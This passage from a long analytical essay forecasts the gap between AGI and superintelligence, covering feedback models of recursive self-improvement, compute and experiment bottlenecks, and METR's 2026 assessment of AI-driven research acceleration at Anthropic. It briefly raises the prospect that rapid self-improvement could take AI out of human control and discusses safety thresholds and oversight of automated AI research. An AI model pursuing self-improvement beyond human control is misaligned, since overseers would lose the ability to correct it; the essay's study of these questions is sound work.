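*Making AI Inevitable* raises a different doubt, based on the frame problem, which is how to pick out what is relevant without first listing everything that is not. A person who sees smoke in the kitchen ignores the colour of the curtains without deciding to. The paper suggests that machines may still have thresholds of this kind to cross. It allows that superintelligence could instead come from biological evolution or modification, although slow biological processes would limit it. If machines cannot solve the frame problem, they will not reach AGI either, so the problem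 is no reason to doubt superintelligence more than AGI.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that machines could improve much on human performance at most tasks, a doubt that doesn't apply to human-level AI. In slides on his and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology", he divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. Chess players face a computational limit, because they cannot calculate far enough ahead. The limit in writing is intrinsic, presumably because a clear letter leaves little room for a better one. Medical researchers are limited by knowledge, which even a brilliant researcher has to get from experiments and patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". If they are right, a machine could match humans at most tasks and then have little room to improve.

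*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that this argument may age as badly as earlier opinions about computer chess. It adds that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. A failed prediction about persuasion suggests that people are poor at telling in advance which tasks have room for improvement, though it does not show that every task does. The disagreement again depends partly on definitions. A machine that was far better than people at programming, mathematics and chip design, but only slightly better at everything else, could transform an economy without surpassing people by enough in every area to count as a superintelligence.

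### Human training data and machine mathematics

Language models first learn by predicting what comes next in text that people wrote. A perfect predictor of human writing would write like a human, including the mistakes, so one might expect such systems to stall near human performance.

A program that imitates people can do somewhat better than they do. If 25 clerks each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, more than half of them will be right on about 98% of questions. A program that learned to give their most common answer would beat every one of them, but it could not give an answer that none of them had thought of.

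To go further, a system needs some source of learning besides human examples. The program AlphaGo first learned Go from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky asks why general problem-solving should be different, given that human civilisation also taught itself. One answer is that Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games and score each one correctly. Chollet observes that even a very simple program can master a task that supplies unlimited training data. A government could not train an AI minister this way, because it could not run the country a million times to see which budgets worked.

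Mathematics is an important test because it is much richer than Go, yet a computer can check a formal proof. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2025 and 2026, and the checks behind them vary:

- In 2025 an AI system found faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing. Anyone can confirm such a method by working through the algebra.
- In 2026 came a proposed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, in a form that Lean can check, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture correctly.
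- OpenAI claims a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can become infinite in a finite time.
- AI systems from both Anthropic and OpenAI have produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Genewein and colleagues call these only "candidate" refutations.

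On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind its Navier-Stokes claim, and many included Lean proofs. OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians don't have to trust OpenAI about the proofs that Lean has checked, but they will have to examine the rest.

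If even a few of the major results survive scrutiny, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions no one had written down. That would be strong evidence against a human-data ceiling in mathematics. It would not show how far the systems surpass people, because a large team of mathematicians might have found the same proofs in another ten years.

It also would not settle what AI can do elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad ability from excellence at one type of task, or ruling it out because of an absurd mistake. Chollet's example of a misleading narrow success is OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned a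 restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

A better sign of general ability would be one system that excels at many unrelated tasks, including tasks its developers did not prepare it for. Chollet's puzzles are meant to measure this by testing how well a system learns something new. In 2019 he thought that systems based on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, could generalise only to situations close to their training data. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view. Recent successes also go beyond mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. But in these cases, too, a computer can check the result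 by running it, so they are weak evidence about superhuman skill at diplomacy or management, where there is no such test.

Progress might also stop for practical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an OECD scenario in which existing methods reach fundamental limits after 2025, and AI systems in 2030 still hallucinate, need a lot of human support and lose track of long tasks. The results of 2026 make a halt at the 2025 level look unlikely, although a later one remains possible. Even a lasting halt would show only that present methods had failed. It would delay superintelligence, perhaps by decades, but researchers could still find another method.

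### Putting "never" into the forecast

A forecaster can turn these doubts into a number by estimating the probability of each claim, assuming that the earlier ones are true. She might be certain that matter can support human-level intelligence, and 97% sure that it can support far more. She might then give a 93% chance that someone will eventually find a way to build such a machine, and a 94% chance that nothing will stop them for good. Multiplying 0.97, 0.93 and 0.94 gives about 0.85, which leaves about a 15% chance that superintelligence is never built. These figures are only illustrative, but writing them down shows where she and a critic disagree. For instance, Thorstad's arguments bear mainly on the 93%, and Narayanan's on the 97%.

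For AGI she can leave out the 97%, and she might raise the 93% because the brain shows that a solution exists. Her probability that superintelligence never arrives must be at least as high as her probability that AGI never arrives, because any superintelligence is also an AGI.

Her 15% chance that superintelligence never arrives makes her median date later. Her median is now the year by which superintelligence would have about a 59% chance (0.50/0.85) of having arrived, assuming that it arrives eventually. She has no 90th percentile date, because her overall chance of arrival never exceeds 85%.

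The table shows the effect of different probabilities that superintelligence never arrives. It assumes that if superintelligence is coming, it has a 50% chance of arriving within 12 years and a 75% chance within 24, with the remaining probability halving every 12 years.

| Chance of "never" | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 years from now | 40 years from now |
| 5% | 13 years | 51 years |
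| 15% | 15 years | None |
| 30% | 22 years | None |
| 50% | None | None |

A small chance of "never" hardly moves the median, but it has a large effect on the late end of the forecast. Two forecasters who disagree only about feasibility might report medians of 12 and 15 years, even though one has no 90th percentile because they put the chance of "never" above 10%. Some forecasts do not separate "late" from "never". In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and the remaining probability covers both later arrival and no arrival.

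Each year without superintelligence is some evidence that it will never arrive. If the forecaster in the table starts with a 15% chance of "never" and superintelligence has not arrived after 24 years, only a quarter of the 85% she gave to its eventual arrival remains, or about 21%. Her chance of "never" rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.2125), or about 41%, even though nobody has discovered a new obstacle. No amount of waiting can confirm "never", though an arrival would disprove it. The same is true of AGI, but "never" should have a smaller share of that forecast.

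## Modelling the time from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters who expect superintelligence still have to estimate how long after AGI it will arrive. Most forecasts of AGI extend a measured trend, but no measured trend covers the period between AGI and superintelligence. The existing trends come from years when people directed AI research. After AGI, AI systems could do most of that research, so each improvement in AI would change how quickly the next one arrives.

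The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares several trends that people use to forecast AGI. One method extends the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, until it amounts to most of the world economy. Other methods extend computing power until it reaches an estimate based on the human brain, or METR's time horizons until they reach the length of task that an automated programmer would need to handle. It is unclear what revenue or time horizon would amount to AGI, but at least the growth rates come from data.

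The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a version of this loop that works through a growing workforce of AI systems that do AI research. Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, but chip companies still needed human engineers. If AI could do all the research, the supply of human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress.

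The feedback loop in which AI improves AI may start later than AGI, because a system that only matches the median person could not run an AI laboratory. It could also start before AGI, if AI masters programming and experiments before ordinary office work. The simplest model avoids this uncertainty by starting when AI can do all AI research.

### The simplest feedback model

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of computers. S is the level of their software, set at 1 at the start, and E is all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The model makes two assumptions:

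1. Research effort per year is proportional to S. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. S = E^r, where r is the returns parameter, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple it to make software twice as efficient.

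To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the one before. But the software is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so the time required changes by only half that factor:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

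| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (1,024 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 years | 25 years | 164 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years | 53 years | about 1,100 years |

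At r = 2, the second doubling takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and the tenth takes 16 days. At r = 0.7, the second takes 16 months and the tenth takes more than 14 years.

A forecast from an ordinary trend is much less sensitive to error than one from the feedback model, because an error in the growth rate affects every doubling equally, while the effect of an error in r grows with each doubling. Suppose AGI needs ten more doublings of something that now doubles every year, which puts it ten years away. If the true growth rate is 20% higher, AGI arrives in 8.3 years, and if it is 20% lower, in 12.5. In the feedback model, with a central value of 1 for r, ten doublings take 6.3 years if r is 20% higher and 25 if it is 20% lower. Over twenty doublings, the trend gives 17 to 25 years and the feedback model gives 8 to 164.

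The length of the first doubling also matters, but it only changes the total time proportionally. If the first doubling takes three months instead of a year, every figure in the table falls by three quarters, so ten doublings at r = 0.7 take about 13 years.

How much the threshold for superintelligence matters depends on r. If one forecaster places it five doublings above the starting point and another places it twenty above, their forecasts differ by about seven months at r = 2 and by more than a thousand years at r = 0.7. Someone who expects a strong intelligence explosion can therefore use a vague definition of superintelligence, and may even be able to forecast the time from AGI to superintelligence more narrowly than the date of AGI. Someone who thinks r is close to 1, or doesn't know its value, has a much wider range of plausible forecasts.

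Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, developed a precursor to the model in 1985, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI supplied the labour behind Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Each doubling would make the AIs work twice as fast, so the next one would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and computing power would become infinite by the end of the fourth year.

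Solomonoff's version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, however advanced computers become. In the formula above, r would have to be infinite. But Ord points out that sustaining Moore's Law has taken more and more labour and money. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that computers could improve much less quickly and still produce the same result. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes a year to develop, the later ones take a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into less than 20 months. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

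The simple model also reaches infinity when r is above 1, after about 3.4 years at r = 2 and 9.2 years at r = 1.2. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers expect the model to stop describing reality at some point before then, as a model of exponential population growth does when food runs short. Some economists nevertheless include infinity in their definitions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. An economist can reject the possibility of an intelligence explosion and still accept that of self-sustaining acceleration.

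### More copies and better minds

In the simplest model, S measures efficiency. Ten doublings of S let a company run 1,024 AI researchers on the computers that used to run one, but each may be no better at research than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more useful.

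It could also be too optimistic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating researchers as interchangeable units of labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, because a thousand students would not necessarily have his ideas. The paper's own model therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If AI cannot do some essential task, greater efficiency at the others may not make up for it.

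Measuring intelligence directly would avoid the problem, but nobody knows which scale to use. Chess Elo ratings, for example, are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's point that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at chess, because those gains look linear partly due to the choice of scale.

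Ord shows that some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm, so people using either scale will agree about whether growth is heading for infinity. But other measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a program makes mistakes less and less often and then stops making them, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its accuracy only rises to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn more slowly or be less creative than a person.

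### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published a more detailed model in 2023, based on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. As the AI Futures Project explains, he based his estimate of the effective compute needed for AGI on comparisons with the human brain. He divided research on chips and software into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them than to automate 20% of them.

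Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold. He let the growth rate change along the way, because AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the development of AI that can do more. He used a standard economic model, in which ideas become harder to find, to estimate how much progress the research would produce.

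This calculation stops at AGI, which Davidson defined as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He defined superintelligence only in words, as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all those tasks. He estimated that, unless people chose to go slower, superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, mainly because AGI would make an enormous amount of research labour available. So one of the best-known early models of AI takeoff (how fast AI improves around and beyond the human level) covers the approach to AGI in much more detail than what follows it.

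The model is now partly of historical interest. The AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. The group now extrapolates from benchmark results instead, which it considers better evidence of what AGI requires than comparisons with the brain.

### Forethought's software explosion

Davidson and Tom Houlden, working with the research organisation Forethought, modelled the later stage in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their model, AI does all the research on AI software while the number of computers stays fixed. The model is close to the simplest one, but it adds an initial boost to progress when AI takes over the research and a ceiling on how far software can improve.

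The ceiling matters because even a loop with a high r stops when there is nothing left to improve. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the explosion lasts four years and makes software 32 times as efficient if the ceiling is five doublings away. If the ceiling is twenty doublings away, it lasts about eight years and makes software about a million times as efficient.

To estimate the ceiling, Davidson interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then asked reviewers to check the results. He and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Its percentiles describe the forecaster's uncertainty only if those ranges do. In the online discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that it was "totally fair" to say that the ceiling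 was far more uncertain than the simulation allowed. A wider range for the ceiling would have given more probability to very dramatic explosions.

Davidson and Houlden measured the size of the intelligence explosion in years of ordinary AI progress and did not set a level at which superintelligence begins. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord summarised Davidson's conclusion as something like five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. A forecaster still has to decide whether five years of progress would turn an AI system that can do all AI research into a superintelligence. That much progress might well make the system better than every individual expert without meeting Google DeepMind's test of outperforming tens of thousands of them.

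### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project models the approach to AGI and the gap together. The AI Futures Project divides its model into three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time horizons to a level at which AI could replace a project's entire coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and labour, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that longer tasks become easier to master as AI improves.
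2. AI automates research judgement, which the Project calls research taste. This is skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. It passes through a superintelligent AI researcher, TED-AI and finally ASI, unless progress stalls first.

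In the third stage, whether progress accelerates depends mainly on taste, because automating more of the coding helps less and less once a project is short of computing power for experiments. As AI improves, each further improvement takes more research effort, but a better AI researcher also learns more from each experiment. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 50% more research effort than the last. If each doubling also makes experiments 60% more useful, the next one takes 1.5/1.6, or 94%, as long. If it makes them only 40% more useful, the next one takes 107% as long. The Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last. In its simulations, the time from SAR to ASI ranges from a few months to much longer. The longer times occur when progress stops accelerating and has to wait for more computing power.

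This model does set a level for superintelligence, based on the best humans' lead over the median professional. But it calculates how good AI is at AI research, and the AI Futures Project describes its method for translating that into general ability as very rough. If AI became superhuman at research but improved more slowly at other skills, such as negotiation, the model could give the wrong date for superintelligence even if it predicted the speed of research correctly.

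Only some of the model's inputs are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo, who has himself forecast the time from AGI to superintelligence, considers it the best existing model of the intelligence explosion. But he doesn't trust it very much to predict when AI will automate coding, and he trusts it even less to predict the speed of takeoff, because few people have studied the intelligence explosion and nobody understands it well.

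### What could lengthen the gap

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did all the other work instantly would only double the project's speed. For similar reasons, Ord doubts that even instantaneous programming would bring AGI much closer.

The simplest model can include this bottleneck. Suppose a shortage of experiments makes research effort grow with the square root of S instead of S, so that software has to become four times as efficient to double the pace of research. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r)/√2 times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, ten doublings take 35 years instead of 6.3, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Someone who knew r exactly could still be wrong by decades about the gap if she misjudged how much research depends on experiments.

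One of the two main replies is that AI with better judgement could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them. The other, which Eli Lifland gives in the AI Futures Project's account of the model, is that a project with vast amounts of labour could switch to kinds of research that need less computing power. Both replies seem plausible but have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do some experiments, since it could not deduce how every new design would behave.

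Data from the physical world could be harder to speed up. Adding more AI systems would not shorten a study that has to follow patients on a heart drug for ten years. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* partly addresses this problem by arguing that a more productive economy can pay for more data collection and more computers. A company that earned large profits from AI could build laboratories and run a thousand studies at once, though money would not make each study much shorter.

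Tasks without a clear score pose a related difficulty. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from a training method in which a computer checks the AI system's answers and rewards the correct ones. He argues that even with unlimited effective compute, present methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks for which nobody can write a reliable check. AI could then become enormously efficient and still be worse than people at some kinds of work. This could delay superintelligence more than AGI, which only has to perform most tasks at a human level.

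Hardware sets another limit, because software improvements eventually run out on a fixed number of computers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reply in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that AI could also improve chip design and, later, the whole chip-making industry. These wider feedback loops could produce an explosion even if software alone never did or soon reached its ceiling. They estimate that each loop could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (about 66 to 100 doublings) before it met physical limits.

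The wider loops would start more slowly because new chips need new factories, whereas a company can install new software in a day. In Ord's example, a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on chips, would normally take decades to develop. Davidson and his co-authors think these loops could still accelerate to very fast rates, and Lifland thinks they make superintelligence within a few years more likely even if a taste-only singularity never happens. The hardware objection is therefore a better reason to expect a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence than a permanent one.

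People might also slow the process down on purpose. Ord lists possible restrictions, including a speed limit on monthly gains in capability, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. If governments limited software to one doubling a year, ten doublings would take ten years at r = 2, just as they do at r = 1. Sceptics reply that the United States and China distrust each other too much to agree on a delay. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he found an agreement not to build superintelligence credible in the long run, although one on self-improvement could be harder to reach soon. This part of the forecast depends on politics, so measuring r cannot show who is right.

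### How long self-improvement could keep accelerating

When 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether recursive self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion, he answered "No", by which he meant it was unlikely but credible. He thinks AI research may still need major breakthroughs, and sees little evidence so far that AI systems can produce them. If AI could replace every kind of researcher, he would find an explosion quite plausible. Almost everyone expects progress to flatten eventually, but he thinks it is unclear whether it would accelerate first. It might instead go faster than it does now and then slow down.

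Ord adds a mathematical argument based on what he calls generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. In the simplest model, AI improves continuously, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research. Ord proves that progress can approach infinity in a finite time only if the steps add up to unlimited improvement and generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into that time. Larger steps cannot compensate if generation time stops shrinking.

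Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can shrink towards zero. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the software that organises its own work, but the gains are limited if the underlying model stays the same. Improvements to a model's initial training take months. Each of these times could fall by a large factor, but he expects each to have a minimum.

The effect of this minimum on a forecast depends on its size. In Solomonoff's example, the first ten doublings take almost exactly four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the ten would take about four years and three months, so the minimum would rule out infinity but hardly change the forecast. If no doubling could take less than six months, the ten would take seven years. A forecaster who only wants to know when AI will reach a certain level therefore has to account for the minimum, even though she can ignore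 Ord's theorem about infinity.

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might develop. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and the time between AI generations falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off. The acceleration is temporary but could still be large. Even if self-improvement only made everything ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress each year.

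A plateau also does not show how capable AI would be when progress levelled off. Progress could stop long before the limits of intelligence, because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a weakness in the first system that started the loop. Ord notes that five years of progress in a single year would have been very disruptive in the years just before his interview, but would have left the world with technology it could more or less manage. The same acceleration from a higher starting point might take AI out of human control.

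Early measurements would not show which of these courses AI was on. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential, and many economists' models would imply that it was heading for infinity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, AI would never reach infinity. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth can give way to faster growth. Measurements of capability are also noisy, and near the border between speeding up and slowing down, a small error reverses the forecast. Forecasters can use new results to correct an AGI forecast every few months, but those results may be of little help in forecasting the time from AGI to superintelligence, which depends on what the loop does later.

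Ord suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reward-based training that follows. If these times kept falling, an acceleration would have more room to continue. If they stopped falling while AI was doing most of the research, the acceleration might be close to its maximum rate.

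## Finding evidence for the model's inputs

Generation times would give forecasters some evidence about a feedback loop that has barely begun, but forecasters need several other measurements. In the feedback model, the time from AGI to superintelligence depends on r, on the length of the first doubling and on how much research has to wait for experiments. Nobody can measure these for AI that does all the research, because no such AI exists yet. But researchers can measure whether progress has sped up since AI began to help, and then try to work out how much of the change AI caused.

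### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed attempt. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and data on how efficient its algorithms had become. The team also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its summary at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

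METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team did not fully agree on the estimate, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

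The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates that progress sped up 1.9 times in the year after October 2025. For example, this would be the speedup if Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 19 in the next year. The estimate depends on which models and tests are included. The table combines figures from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

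| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's figure, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

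The unreleased models matter more than the small rise from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. One good idea could cause a single jump, so it would be weak evidence of a feedback loop. The scores of the later, unreleased models are hard to reconcile with a single jump, but outsiders cannot test those models.

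METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own. METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

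The estimate could be too high or too low. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress was slow for reasons unrelated to AI, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration. But AI could also take over more research tasks and speed progress up further, which would make a figure based on the past year too low.

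### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

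Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

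This is a reasonable defence, but it means that safety and commercial secrecy are both reasons not to publish. A better understanding of what drives the loop is more useful to competitors, so a company is less likely to share it.

An earlier document shows how much can depend on the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

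The number 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. From the public version, she judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

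Nobody paid METR for the work. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. However, Anthropic invited METR in, shortly before first selling shares to the public, and decided what readers could see.

### From twice as fast to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7

A doubling of progress is not yet an input to the feedback model, because only the part that AI causes feeds back into further progress. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. One calculation that gives roughly this result treats the causes as multiplying each other, so that AI's 80% share becomes an exponent:

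2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for all other causes together

Multiplying 1.74 by 1.15 gives the total speed-up of 2. The estimate of 1.74 for the AI-driven part is uncertain because both the total speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. With the same 80% share, a total speed-up of 1.3 would give an AI-driven part of about 1.2, and a total of 3 would give about 2.4. If the total is 2 but AI's share is half, the AI-driven part is 1.4.

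Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistants do not supply. They used the 1.7 figure to filter the many simulated futures that the AI Futures Model produces from different inputs. They discarded the futures in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate, then looked at how the rest continued. Before this filtering, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which forecast the fastest progress, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that date below 4%.

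Filtering works well when the model is right and events have followed one of its less likely cases. But a result with such a low probability under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes that could explain the surprise and reached no strong conclusions. Their filtered forecast therefore relies on the extreme cases of a model they have reason to doubt.

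Other people who study the loop were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study of how people forecast such an acceleration. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* noted that, if recent trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months "in under a decade", and that in some economic models, many years of progress took only months once AI agents automated the research. A year later, AI was apparently speeding up research considerably while still working mainly as an assistant, well before it could run such projects alone.

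### Computing power, staff estimates and other companies

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but by 22 November he was arguing that AI's share of the acceleration was probably much smaller than 80%.

Tadepalli begins with experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In a model of Greenblatt's, having twice the experimental compute predicted by the past trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very probably exceeded the trend, since a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

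Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter as much as AI, but his example doesn't give it a large enough share of the acceleration. If total progress doubled and experimental compute supplied a factor of 1.24, the other causes would have to supply 2/1.24, or about 1.6, which is still 69% of the acceleration on the multiplying scale used above. For experimental compute to matter as much as AI, it must have grown even faster than in his example, or AI must have helped much less than METR thinks.

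It is also hard to say what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the computers' effect too. But the distinction between better software and more computers matters for a forecast of the gap, because AI software can improve without new computers, while buying computers ahead of trend every year soon becomes very expensive.
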